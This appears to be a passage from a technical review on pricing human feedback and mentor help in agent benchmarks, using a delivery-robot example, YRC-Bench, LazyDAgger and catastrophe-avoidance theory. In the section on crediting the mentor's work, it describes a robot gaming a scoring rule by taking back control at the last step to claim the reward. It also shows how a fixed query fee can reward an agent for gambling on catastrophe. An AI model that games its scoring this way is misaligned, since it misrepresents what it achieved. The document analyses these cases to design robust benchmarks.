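The workload of a query can depend on how it is put as well as on its type. Merker and colleagues found that the workload of answering comparisons fell significantly when the robot told people which aspect of the movement to focus on. For demonstrations, the workload also depends on the controls. In *DexDirect* (2026), guiding a robot arm by hand had an average workload of 2.01, compared with 3.08 and 3.81 for two methods of remote control. Hand guidance takes more physical effort than answering a comparison, but it avoids the mental effort of steering from a distance.

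Scores like these don't convert easily into prices. The difference between 3.8 and 31.7 doesn't mean that a demonstration should be priced at about eight times a comparison. People fill in the questionnaire after a whole session, so the score doesn't measure a single query, and the scores of two sessions can't be added like minutes. Studies also use different scales. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found that people did not generally consider rating clips of behaviour difficult, but it scored workload from 1 to 7, so its figures can't be compared directly with Merker and colleagues'.

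Low workload doesn't guarantee useful answers either. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had 44 people sort crates alongside a robot in virtual reality and rate whether it kept enough distance. One group gave ratings whenever they liked, and the other got a prompt after every third crate. The prompted group gave more ratings (9.2 per person instead of 5.2), and the study found no credible difference in workload or in time per rating. But 93% of the prompted ratings were positive, compared with 78% of the others, and they were a poorer measure of how safe people felt. The prompts came just as the robot finished a delivery, which may have encouraged positive answers. Queries from an agent in a benchmark are also prompts, because the agent decides when to ask.

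Effort is better used as a limit. The designer can price queries by the minutes they take, but cap how many one person answers in a session. The pilot can set that cap by showing when people report fatigue or start making more errors. This protects the teacher without anyone having to decide how many seconds a point of frustration is worth.

### Charging in money

Money is the natural unit when different queries need different people. Workers in one study of hate speech on TikTok earned £9 an hour, or about $12. According to *Metric Match* (2026), a cancer specialist's labelling can cost up to $500 an hour. A 20-second comparison would cost about 7 cents at the first rate and $2.78 at the second.

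The wage cancels out of the price ratios if the same person answers every query, but not if people on different wages do. For example, if any resident of the block can compare two deliveries but only a trained operator paid $36 an hour can demonstrate one, the comparison costs 7 cents and the demonstration 60 cents, a ratio of 9 instead of 3.

Money has its own problems. Wages vary between countries and years, so the same benchmark would have different prices in different places. The total also depends on what the designer counts. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" referred to one person or several:

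| Cost per 100 examples | Crowdworkers | Local students |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | $40.98 | $68.75 |
| Correct examples | $59.82 | $85.13 |
| Usable examples | $93.33 | Lower than for crowdworkers |

The crowdworkers were no longer cheaper once the researchers counted what they had paid workers whose answers they discarded. A benchmark that prices queries in money should include the cost of discarded answers.

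### When the teacher is an AI

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) gives an example in which human judgments at $5 each add up to $50,000 for one round of evaluation. An AI teacher's labels are priced by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, and can be much cheaper. In the TikTok study, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a human label cost 8.3 cents and one from the language model GPT-5.2 cost a tenth of a cent.

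How much a model saves over human labellers depends heavily on the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimated that labelling one example cost at most a quarter of a cent with a model on the researchers' own computers, but about 36 cents with GPT-5.2 Pro, a top commercial model. Crowdworkers cost £0.41 per example, or about 55 cents. That figure seems to cover labels from three people, so a single person would have been cheaper than GPT-5.2 Pro.

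Price ratios also differ. GPT-5.2 Pro cost $21 per million tokens read and $168 per million written. Suppose the model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 5 for a comparison, and reads 1,000 and writes 500 for a demonstration. The comparison costs 4.3 cents and the demonstration 10.5 cents, a ratio of 2.5. If the model also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the costs rise to 21 and 27 cents, and the ratio falls to 1.3.

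One answer may not be enough, since *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* notes that an AI judge's scores vary. Asking several AI judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes, a problem that *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) discusses. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that n judges are worth when any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ:

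independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A panel of 32 judges with a correlation of 0.3 is worth about 3.1 independent votes. At 36 cents per judge, the panel costs $11.52, or $3.71 per independent vote.

The fee may also understate the real cost. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* points out that AI companies currently sell their services at a considerable loss, and that a service's price differs from the resources it uses. A benchmark should therefore record the model and the token counts, so that readers can apply later prices.

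Whether to use these fees depends on who will teach the agent after the benchmark. If an AI will answer the agent's questions in real use, the benchmark should charge what that AI costs. If the AI only stands in for a person during testing, its fee doesn't measure the burden the agent would place on that person, so the benchmark should base its charges on the time people took in the pilot.

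## Pricing a handover of control to a mentor

A pilot can measure how many seconds a handover takes. But handovers differ from other queries because the mentor earns part of the return that the benchmark uses to score the agent. Besides setting a price, the designer has to decide whether the mentor's part counts toward the agent's score and whether the agent may learn from what the mentor did.

### Help, protection and a demonstration

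A handover can help in three ways at once. The mentor does part of the task, so the return can rise immediately. The mentor may also prevent harm, such as a fall down the stairs. And if the agent can watch, the handover is also a demonstration of the right moves.

Suppose the delivery robot has five parcels for the same customer and doesn't know where the customer wants them. Guessing earns 1 point per delivery on average, or 5 in total. If the robot hands over the first delivery and copies the mentor's route for the other four, it earns 10 points for 90 seconds of the mentor's time. If the rules don't let it learn from watching, it needs five handovers, or 450 seconds, for the same 10 points. A demonstration on a practice run would also let it earn 10 points and would take only 60 seconds. A handover makes more sense when the robot knows where to go but can't get there safely by itself,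 perhaps because the route includes a steep ramp.

The agent learns from a handover in some studies but not in others. In the benchmark by Danesh and colleagues, the novice's skills are fixed before the test, so it gets the mentor's help but doesn't learn from it. When Hoque and colleagues train a robot with LazyDAgger, they add the mentor's moves to its training data. They also add random noise to those moves so that the robot sees what the mentor does in a wider range of situations. In three simulated tasks, robots trained without the noise did worse. On a real delivery, though, noise would make the mentor's driving worse, so a handover that teaches the agent more can help less with the delivery itself. Hoque and colleagues left the noise out of their cloth-folding test, where the robot was no longer learning.

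A handover should have the same price whether or not the agent is allowed to learn from it, because the mentor spends the same time either way. Any benefit from learning will show up in the agent's later returns. But the benchmark's rules have to specify whether learning is allowed, since an agent that can learn from the mentor can reach the same return with far fewer handovers.

### Who gets credit for the mentor's work

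It is safer to count all the return and deduct points for the mentor's time than to count only the reward that arrives while the agent is in control. The second rule is easy to exploit. If the delivery robot's 2 points arrive when the parcel reaches its destination, the robot could let the mentor drive nine steps, take back control for the last one and collect both points. Under the same rule, a robot that drove nine steps itself and asked for help with a heavy door at the end would get nothing.

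However, the total doesn't show what the agent can do without help. In the cloth experiment by Hoque and colleagues, the robot's policy completed the task in none of ten trials when working alone. With LazyDAgger deciding when to call a person, the same policy succeeded in eight, and the person made 43 of the 90 moves. Which result matters depends on whether a person will be on call when the robot is used. In their simulated experiments, the researchers tested the trained robots without help and also counted how much help they had needed during training. A benchmark can likewise publish both scores.

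*Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and measures how much better the expert is than the learner. The method divides each training episode into blocks of several steps and randomly chooses whether the expert or the learner controls each block. Longer blocks make the comparison clearer, because the outcome of a single move depends mostly on the moves that follow it. Because the choice doesn't depend on the situation, the expert and the learner start their blocks from equally difficult situations on average.

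This comparison wouldn't be fair in a benchmark where the agent chooses when to hand over. A sensible agent calls the mentor at the hardest moments, so the mentor's steps might earn less reward than the agent's even if the mentor is better at everything. To measure how much the mentor contributed, a designer would need some extra runs with random handovers.

Affinita and colleagues also explain why an agent that seeks only return may never become independent. Once the learner is as good as the expert, it makes no difference to the return who acts, so the learner has no reason to stop using the expert. Their method therefore maximises

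return − c × σ × (expert's share of the blocks)

where σ measures how much results vary between blocks and c is the price. Across 34 tasks, the expert's share fell to zero as the learner improved, and it fell faster when the expert was weaker.

### How YRC-Bench charges for a mentor

Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *YRC-Bench* (short for "yield and request control"). They say its main difficulty is that the agent has to learn when to call an expert without ever working with one during training. An earlier preprint sets out the scoring rule.

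The researchers train the novice on one set of tasks, such as small mazes, and test it on another, such as larger mazes. The expert is usually a program trained on the test tasks. To set the price, they run the expert alone on the test tasks and calculate its average reward per step:

R̄ = expert's average return / expert's average number of steps

In the test, a *coordination policy* decides at every step whether the novice or the expert moves. The score is

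score = return − α × R̄ × (number of expert steps)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how expensive help is. The formula printed in the preprint subtracts α·R̄ at every step, but the text calls it the cost of querying the expert, so it presumably applies only when the expert acts.

Suppose a mentor working alone earns 10 points in 20 steps, so R̄ is 0.5. At α = 0.4, each mentor step deducts 0.2 points. An agent that hands over the whole task earns 10 points, loses 4 and nets 6, while an agent that earns 9 points with five mentor steps loses 1 and nets 8. At α = 1, handing over the whole task deducts 20 × 0.5 = 10 points, which is all the mentor earns, so the agent nets zero. In practice the net is only about zero, because R̄ is an estimate and episodes vary.

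Danesh and colleagues don't choose a single α. They test each agent at six values, plot its score against α, and use the area under the resulting curve as its final score. Here are the results for the two agents above and a third that earns 7 points without help:

| α | Hands over everything | Uses five mentor steps | Works alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 8.33 | 8.58 | 7 |
| 1/3 | 6.67 | 8.17 | 7 |
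| 1/2 | 5.00 | 7.75 | 7 |
| 2/3 | 3.33 | 7.33 | 7 |
| 5/6 | 1.67 | 6.92 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 6.50 | 7 |
| Area under the curve | 3.47 | 6.28 | 5.83 |

The agent that uses five mentor steps has the largest area, although the one that works alone scores higher at the two highest prices.

If an agent behaves the same at every α, its score falls linearly as α rises, and the area under that line is 5/6 of its score at the midpoint, α = 7/12. Averaging over the six prices therefore ranks such agents as if the designer had picked only that price. This seems to apply to the coordination policy in the preprint, which doesn't take α as an input. A sweep tests more when agents receive the price as an input and can adjust to it.

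Scaling the charge by R̄, the mentor's average return, makes it comparable across tasks with very different scoring. If a game awards 1,000 points instead of 10, the charge for help also rises a hundredfold. But the charge doesn't measure human effort, because handing over a whole task always incurs α times the mentor's average return, whether the mentor works for one minute or an hour. And if that average return is negative, the charge is negative too, so the agent gains reward by asking for help.

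### What the benchmark found

The preprint compares 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. Many methods hand control to an expert when the novice's confidence falls below a threshold. Some do so when a situation looks unlike the training tasks. The simplest method hands over control with a fixed probability at each step.

Since no expert is available in training, Danesh and colleagues set these thresholds and probabilities by simulating the handover on the training tasks. They train a weaker copy of the novice to stand in for the novice, and the real novice stands in for the expert. Methods tuned this way had the best score in 14 of the 19 environments.

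No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Current methods also scored well below agents that had trained on the test tasks with the real expert. To find out why, the researchers chose among the candidate policies with perfect knowledge of their test scores, but this helped little in most environments. Replacing the candidates with policies trained on the test tasks helped substantially in 10 of the 19 environments, which suggests that the rules the methods considered were too simple.

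Random asking may have succeeded partly because YRC-Bench penalizes each step the mentor controls but adds no penalty for each handover. An agent that tosses a coin at each of 20 steps gives the mentor control for ten steps on average, in about five separate handovers. At the delivery robot's times, this would take a person 218 seconds, compared with 90 for a single ten-step handover. The benchmark's experts were programs, so no person was interrupted, but a penalty for each interruption would probably lower the random agent's rank.

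### Charging by the step, by the handover or for both

In the running example, a mentor takes 30 seconds to take over and 6 seconds for each step. Five separate one-step handovers therefore take 5 × (30 + 6) = 180 seconds, while one five-step handover takes 30 + 5 × 6 = 60. A designer could try to summarise this with a single rate. The ten-step handover takes 90 seconds, so the rate could be 9 seconds per step or 90 per handover:

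| Help given | Actual time | Charge at 9 s per step | Charge at 90 s per handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five one-step handovers | 180 s | 45 s | 450 s |
| One five-step handover | 60 s | 45 s | 90 s |
| One ten-step handover | 90 s | 90 s | 90 s |

Either rate is right only for the ten-step handover. Charging by the step makes brief interruptions far too cheap. Charging by the handover makes them too expensive, and also encourages the agent to leave the mentor in control, since further steps are free. A price with two parts gets every row right:

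price of a handover of k steps = 30 + 6k seconds

This is equivalent to Hoque and colleagues' measure of burden, where L is the length of one change of control in steps. A handover involves two changes, so 30 seconds per handover is 15 seconds per change, or 2.5 steps.

With real cloth, LazyDAgger burdened the person less than SafeDAgger once L was above 0.28. The researchers found very different thresholds on their simulated tasks:

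| Task | LazyDAgger is less of a burden if L is above |
|---|---|
| Simulated cheetah | 0 |
| Real cloth | 0.28 |
| Simulated cloth | 1.5 |
| Simulated two-legged walker | 4.3 |
| Simulated four-legged ant | 7.6 |

At the delivery robot's figure of 2.5, LazyDAgger would be less of a burden on the first three tasks and more of one on the last two. But burden has to be considered together with performance. On the ant, SafeDAgger used much less help than LazyDAgger, but it trained the worst-performing robot in the comparison.

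### Paying the mentor to stand by

A robot can also take up a mentor's time without calling them. Suppose a mentor is available for an hour and the delivery robot makes a single ten-step handover. If the mentor can do other work in the meantime, the robot has used 90 seconds of their time. If the mentor has to watch throughout, like the backup driver in a self-driving car, the robot has used 3,600 seconds. If the mentor can watch eight robots at once, each robot's share is 450 seconds.

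Hoque and colleagues point out that several earlier methods let the person decide when to step in, which assumes that someone is always watching. This may not be practical when there are many robots. If the robot asks for help instead, the person can look away, but only if the robot reliably detects when it needs help. Both of LazyDAgger's failures in the cloth trials happened because the robot didn't ask for help when it should have.

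The mentor also has to arrive in time. Hoque and colleagues assume that the task can pause while control changes hands, which is true of a robot folding cloth but not of a car on a motorway.

Standby time should be reported separately from the price per handover, because it doesn't depend on how often the agent asks. A designer can charge for each minute the mentor is on duty and divide the charge by the number of agents sharing the mentor. If the benchmark requires a watcher for every agent, agents that finish equally fast get the same charge, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The charge matters when some agents need a watcher and others only need someone on call.

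### Asking a mentor to avoid a catastrophe

So far, a mistake has cost the agent some return, which it could make up later. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study mistakes that are irreparable. In their model, the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The probability of getting through the whole run is therefore the product of the payoffs:

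chance of no catastrophe = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

An agent that is 99% safe at each of 100 steps has a high average payoff of 0.99, but its chance of getting through all 100 steps safely is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

At each step, the agent can act or query the mentor. If it queries, the mentor's action is carried out and the agent sees what it was, so one query provides both protection and a demonstration. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. Regret measures how much less safe the agent is than the mentor:

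regret = (product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs)

Plaut and colleagues want total regret to shrink to zero as the run gets longer, and the number of queries to grow more slowly than the number of steps, so that the agent asks less and less often. The regret goal is much stricter than usual because it is meant for settings where one mistake is final. Most theories of learning let total regret grow as long as the average per step shrinks, so an agent could make 100 serious mistakes in 10,000 steps and still be on track to meet that weaker goal.

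In general, no agent can achieve both. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one region doesn't help the agent find the right action in another. If there are many more regions than queries, the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over a long run catastrophe becomes almost certain, even though the mentor would have been perfectly safe.

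It becomes possible under two further assumptions. The mentor's behaviour must follow a pattern simple enough to learn, and what the mentor does in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent learns to predict the mentor's action, and occasionally asks the mentor at random to improve its predictions. It also asks whenever the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor took the predicted action. The predictions keep the number of mistakes low, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Plaut and colleagues prove that the two together make the regret go to zero.

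In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this to agents that also have to earn reward. They illustrate the problem with a choice between two unmarked actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't try both, so without help or prior knowledge it can only guess. They prove that, under similar assumptions, an agent with a mentor can earn nearly as much reward per step as the mentor while asking for help less and less often.

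The decline can be very slow. If n numbers describe a situation, the limit on queries grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Leaving out constant factors, the limit for a million steps would be about 32,000 queries when n = 1 and about 530,000 when n = 10. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

### Why a fixed fee can reward a gamble

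Suppose a benchmark scored agents in the catastrophe model by their chance of survival minus a fixed penalty per query. Since the chance of survival can't exceed 1, an agent that made more than 100 queries at a penalty of 0.01 each would score below zero, and it would do better never to ask. That limit is the same for a run of a thousand steps or a million. But according to the theory, in the hardest cases, an agent with a fixed number of queries is almost sure to cause a catastrophe if the run is long enough.

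The same thing can happen with ordinary returns. Suppose the delivery robot has 100 deliveries to make, each worth 2 points, and has to pass a stairwell on every trip. If it passes alone, it has a 1% chance of falling and being destroyed, which ends the run before that delivery earns anything. A mentor can always steer it past safely, for a fee of 0.5 points.

A robot that always asks scores 100 × 1.5 = 150 points. One that never asks scores about 125.5 on average and has a 63% chance of falling down the stairs at some point. The highest expected score, about 156.6, goes to a robot that asks on the first 72 deliveries and then stops. With only 28 deliveries left, the points it could lose by falling are too few to justify the fee. This robot still has a 25% chance of falling. If the fee were 0.8 points, the robot that never asks would score higher on average than the one that always asks.

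The benchmark ends after 100 deliveries, but the owner would still have wanted the robot afterwards, and someone might have been standing at the bottom of the stairs. If the designer can put a number on these losses, it belongs in the true reward. In this example, deducting more than 48 points for a fall makes asking the best choice on every delivery. If no number seems defensible, the designer can set a maximum rate of irreversible errors and rank only the agents that stay below it. Plaut and colleagues similarly keep regret and the number of queries as separate objectives, because it is unclear how to trade one for the other.

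### Consultation leaves the agent in control

Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, study consultation between two language models, a cheap one that does the work and a stronger one that only advises. A small program called ARIA decides when to consult, such as before the next step, when progress stalls or just before the final answer. It learns from a score that deducts a fixed price for each consultation:

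score = success (0 or 1) − λ × (cost of one consultation / cost of consulting at every opportunity) × (number of consultations)

If λ is 0.1, consulting at every opportunity costs about a tenth of the reward for solving a task. Unlike α·R̄, this price is based on the advisor's cost relative to that of other ways of using it.

On 50 software repair tasks, the cheap model solved 18% alone for $11.48 in total, and the strong model solved 62% for $45.90. With ARIA, the cheap model solved 48% for $22.09. Timing mattered a great deal: consulting about as often but at random moments solved only 28%. The price mattered too:

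| λ | Consultations per task | Tasks solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.78 | 48.0% | $22.09 |
| 0.35 | 2.03 | 34.0% | $18.78 |
| 0.50 | 1.55 | 29.3% | $16.63 |

The researchers calculated the policies for the two higher prices from episodes recorded at λ = 0.10, so an agent trained at those prices might have done better.

An agent can ignore a mentor's advice, but in a handover the mentor acts directly. Of the repair tasks that still failed with ARIA, 58% failed mainly because the working model didn't act on advice it had received. People who checked a sample of these failures for Sowietzki and colleagues confirmed that the model had received relevant advice. But in customer service tasks, the working model rarely ignored advice.

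A consultation protects less than a handover because the robot may ignore the advice, even if it takes less of the mentor's time. Suppose telling the delivery robot what to do takes 20 seconds, compared with 36 for a one-step handover. If the robot follows the advice only half the time, each piece of advice it follows takes 40 seconds of the mentor's time on average. The benchmark should still charge 20 seconds per consultation, because that is what the mentor spent, and the ignored advice will show up in the robot's lower return.

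Consulting a mentor can put private information at risk as well as take time. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code*, study a small programming agent that runs on a company's own computer and asks a stronger model in the cloud for advice. Each question can reveal private code. They trained the agent to describe private items by role instead of name, and the average number of private names in a question fell from 4.42 to 1.20. The trained agent solved 37.6% of repair tasks, up from 24.6%, but it solved 36.2% without any advice, so little of the improvement came from the advice.

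Jiang and colleagues also tried instructing the untrained agent to protect privacy. It asked less often but revealed no less per question. A benchmark that reported only total disclosure would not have shown this, so they recommend reporting both how often an agent consults and what each consultation reveals. The same applies to handovers, where a low total can mean short handovers or few of them.

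### Fees for handing over a single decision

In *learning to defer*, a system hands over single decisions instead of control of a robot. For example, it might pass a suspicious payment to one of several fraud experts. The usual aim is to minimise the cost of errors plus a fee for the expert. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, add a second fee for information that the system can buy for the expert, such as further details of the transaction:

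total cost = expected loss from errors + expert's fee + information fee

Information is worth buying for an expert if it reduces the expected loss by more than its fee. This can change which expert is best. Suppose an error costs 1 point and a customer's payment history costs 0.02:

| Expert | Fee | Error rate alone | Total cost alone | Error rate with history | Total cost with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
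| Senior | 0.10 | 5% | 0.15 | 4% | 0.16 |
| Junior | 0.05 | 12% | 0.17 | 2% | 0.09 |

The junior expert is much the better choice if the system provides the history, but otherwise the system should choose the senior expert. Giving the history to the senior expert isn't worthwhile. A benchmark that charged only for the expert would leave out the cost of the history that made the junior expert's answer good.

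Training a system on these fees can also go wrong. Montreuil and colleagues show that one natural training method, which multiplies a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the information, can pick the wrong expert because of an option nobody would use. In their example, one expert costs 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while another costs 0.20 either way. The first is better, since the system can skip the information. But the 0.90 option still raises the first expert's training loss, and the method picks the second. If an agent trained this way ranks badly, the training method may be at fault, and changing the prices of options the agent should never use could change its rank.

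## Setting the prices and ranking agents by them

A designer who has measured both the bits in an answer and the minutes it takes would do better to charge for the minutes. This rewards an agent for asking good questions, instead of penalising it for them as a charge per bit would.

### Charging for bits or for minutes

Suppose two delivery robots need to learn whether a customer prefers the door or the locker, and the street or the courtyard, and their teacher never errs. One robot asks for two well-chosen comparisons, which take 40 seconds in total and give 1 bit each. The other asks for the same two and then eight more whose answers it could have worked out from the first two, using 200 seconds in total. The extra answers give 0 bits, so under a charge per bit both robots are charged for 2 bits.

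In general, the expected information gains from a series of answers add up to the agent's initial uncertainty minus its average uncertainty at the end. Under a charge per bit, two agents that start with the same beliefs and end up equally certain therefore pay the same on average, however many questions they asked.

Pricing queries by the number of bits their answers give also raises the price of the better question. Comparing the street door with the street locker would cost twice as much as comparing the door with the courtyard locker, because the answer gives twice as many bits, even though both comparisons take 20 seconds.

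Dividing the bits by the time shows what a charge per bit leaves out:

| Query | Bits per minute if the teacher never errs | Bits per minute if one answer in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label on the late delivery | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Comparison, street door or street locker | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Demonstration | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Ten-step handover, with the robot watching | 1.3 | 0.9 |

If every bit costs the same, a robot has no reason to prefer the queries at the top of the table. A handover and two comparisons each give 2 bits, so they would cost the same, even though the handover takes 90 seconds of a mentor's time and the two comparisons take 40 seconds in total. Under a charge per minute, the handover would cost 2.25 times as much.

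The rates can vary within a query type. A label on an on-time delivery gives 4.9 bits per minute, and an agent can raise its rate by choosing carefully what to show its teacher. A benchmark should reward this skill, and charging per minute does so without anyone having to calculate the bits.

### What bits are still good for

The best case for pricing queries by the information they provide comes from benchmarks meant to measure what an agent can do by itself. Suppose the test is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, and the teacher has the answer key. An agent that asks which option is right gets the whole answer in about two seconds. If the teacher's time is charged by the minute, this costs almost nothing, so an agent that knows nothing gets a near-perfect score.

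Counting the bits a teacher supplies shows how much of the answer the agent worked out itself. The right answer to a four-way question contains 2 bits. An agent that asks the whole question gets both from the teacher, while one that has already ruled out two options and asks only about the other two gets 1. The two requests take the same time, so measuring the teacher's help in minutes would miss this difference.

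The designer can make a rough version of this count without knowing the agent's beliefs, because an answer can't carry more bits than the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers. *Beyond Labels* lists these upper limits for its word-sorting queries. For example, picking one of four words and labelling it has eight possible answers, so the answer carries at most 3 bits. For some queries the limit is far too high to be useful. The delivery robot's ten-step route, for instance, takes 20 bits to write down but gives only 2 bits about the reward.

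Benchmark designers should therefore report bits in a separate column next to the score, rather than deduct them from the return, to show how much of the result came from the teacher. If the benchmark is meant only to test self-reliance, the designer could also cap the bits an agent may receive.

### Prices set by equal results

A designer might instead price each type of query by how many queries of another type it replaces. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, one demonstration replaced about 20 comparisons on a driving task, so a demonstration would cost about 20 times as much as a comparison.

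At that price, an agent would gain nothing by choosing the demonstration, even though at the delivery robot's times a demonstration takes 60 seconds and 20 comparisons take 400. An exchange rate is more useful as an upper limit, because a demonstration is worth requesting as long as it costs less than the comparisons it replaces.

Exchange rates also change with the number of answers and with who gives them. In an experiment with a real robot arm, Bıyık and colleagues compared learning from five demonstrations with learning from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They chose these numbers so that a simulated agent would learn about equally well from either. Each of the last four demonstrations was therefore worth slightly fewer than four comparisons, although the first had replaced about ten on a simulated version of the task. When 15 people did the teaching, they judged that the robot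 trained on the mixture did the task better, probably because many of them had struggled to steer the arm. But they also had to wait about 45 seconds for the program to generate each comparison, or more than 11 minutes in total, and exchange rates between answers don't include this time.

Sometimes there is no exchange rate between demonstrations (example answers) and comparisons. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) trained small language models on mixtures of the two. On three of its four tasks, a set of 5,000 examples with one quarter demonstrations worked about as well as a set of 20,000 with three quarters demonstrations. The larger set had 13,750 more demonstrations and 1,250 more comparisons, so no positive prices could make the two sets cost the same.

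### A sixteen-fold saving, recalculated

The arithmetic behind an exchange rate also needs checking. In *Learning Memory Mechanisms for Decision Making through Demonstrations*, Yue, Liu and Stone (2024) studied tasks in which an agent must remember something it saw much earlier. In one task, Mortar Mayhem, the agent sees a series of commands and must later carry them out from memory. An expert can demonstrate the task and can also annotate the demonstration by marking which earlier moment each decision depended on.

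An agent with 4,000 demonstrations, 400 of them annotated, did as well as one with 16,000 plain demonstrations. Yue and colleagues divided 16,000 by 400 and concluded that each annotation was worth 40 additional demonstrations. Collecting 40 demonstrations takes a person 2,000 seconds and annotating one takes 126.6 seconds, so they reported a 16-fold saving in human labour for this task and a 14-fold saving for a second task, Hallway.

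But the annotations didn't replace all 16,000 demonstrations, because the agent that used them still needed 4,000 of its own. They replaced 12,000, or 30 each. On Hallway they replaced 5,000, or 20 each. Charging for all the human time gives much smaller savings:

| | Mortar Mayhem | Hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one demonstration | 50 s | 12.9 s |
| Time to annotate one | 126.6 s | 35.9 s |
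| Total with annotations | 250,640 s | 73,475 s |
| Total without annotations | 800,000 s | 129,000 s |
| Reported saving | 16-fold | 14-fold |
| Saving when all demonstration time counts | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Saving for someone who already has the smaller set | 11.8-fold | 7.2-fold |

A benchmark that starts every agent from nothing should use the second-to-last row. The last row is for someone deciding whether to annotate existing demonstrations or collect more. Even these savings may be optimistic, since the human times come from only ten demonstrations per task and a program made the annotations used in training. People would sometimes mark the wrong moment, and when the researchers randomly shifted the remembered moments, typically by around 20 steps, success on Mortar Mayhem fell from 99.8% to 21.2%.

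On another task, Searing Spotlights, annotations made no significant difference, so one annotation was worth roughly zero demonstrations. A price based on equal results would be 30, 20 or about 0 demonstrations per annotation, depending on the task. Time is a far steadier basis for a price, since an annotation takes as long as 2.5 demonstrations on Mortar Mayhem and 2.8 on Hallway.

### The price per minute inside a time budget

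A benchmark that limits the teacher's time, without naming any price, still sets one. Mathematicians find it with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a number that turns a limit into a fee. Suppose each agent may use at most B minutes. We remove the limit and deduct λ points per minute instead, so that the agent maximises

G − λ × (t_L·n_L + t_C·n_C + t_D·n_D + t_H·n_H)

where t is the time one query of each type takes, and G and n are the return and the query counts, as before. If λ is zero, the agent asks for all the help that is of any use. As λ rises, it asks for less, until at some value it chooses to use just B minutes. At that fee the limit no longer matters, and λ is roughly the extra return that one more minute of the teacher's time would bring.

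In this formula, λ × t is the price of one query. The fee λ cancels when we divide one price by another, so under a time budget the price ratios equal the time ratios. For the delivery robot, a demonstration must cost three times as much as a comparison, whatever the size of the budget.

To put a number on λ, suppose the robot serves three customers who are expecting 12, 6 and 2 parcels, and it can only ask for comparisons. Each customer has two unknown wishes. One comparison settles one wish and adds half a point per parcel:

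| Parcels | Value of one comparison | Value per minute of the teacher's time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 points | 18 points |
| 6 | 3 points | 9 points |
| 2 | 1 point | 3 points |

With a budget of 80 seconds, the robot can make four comparisons and should use them for the two customers with the most parcels. A robot with no time limit would make the same four comparisons if charged any fee between 3 and 9 points per minute. For a budget of 40 seconds, the matching fee would be between 9 and 18 points per minute.

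With a budget of 60 seconds, the robot would make three comparisons, but no fee makes three the only best choice. If the fee is below 9 points per minute, the robot would make at least four, and if it is above 9, at most two. At exactly 9, two, three and four are equally good. Because queries come in whole numbers, a fee can't always lead to the same choice as a budget.

The matching fee also differs between agents. Suppose another robot chooses its comparisons so badly that each is worth only a third as much. Under the same 80-second budget, its matching fee is between 1 and 3 points per minute. A budget gives every agent the same amount of the teachers' time, while under a fee each agent stops asking when another query would be worth less than the fee. A designer should probably set a budget if they know how many hours the teachers have, and a fee if they know what an hour of the teachers'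 time is worth.

### How an agent can weigh bits against cost

Even when the benchmark prices queries in minutes, an agent can use bits of information to decide what to ask, but it needs a formula that combines bits with time. The simplest, used in *Beyond Labels*, divides a query's expected bits by its expected time in seconds.

Measuring queries by the time they take can change which one looks best. In simulations in *Beyond Labels*, picking the most positive word from a list of ten taught the program more per query than picking from three, but less per second. For rankings, lists of ten words, the longest considered, taught it the most per second. The best query also depended on the interface. With a different set of assumed response times, it was picking from just two words. Plain labels required the most queries and the most time. Reaching 75% accuracy took about 1,300 labels, or 95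 minutes at 4.4 seconds each, compared with less than an hour for picking or ranking.

The stopping rule by Bıyık and colleagues, described earlier, subtracts the cost from the bits instead. The cost can depend on how long the question takes, how many similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard the question is to interpret. The formula has the same form as the one for a time budget, with bits in place of return. The agent can use it to decide when to stop, which it can't do with a rate alone, but someone has to decide how many bits a second is worth.

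Fitzgerald, Koppol and their co-authors chose a less obvious formula for *INQUIRE* (2023), an algorithm that lets a robot choose the type of each query as well as its content. It divides the bits by the logarithm of the cost. The three formulas disagree about the delivery robot's first query:

| Query | Bits per minute | Bits minus 0.02 per second | Bits divided by the natural logarithm of the seconds |
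|---|---|---|---|
| Label on the late delivery | **3.3** | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Comparison | 3.0 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Demonstration | 2.0 | **0.80** | **0.49** |
| Ten-step handover | 1.3 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

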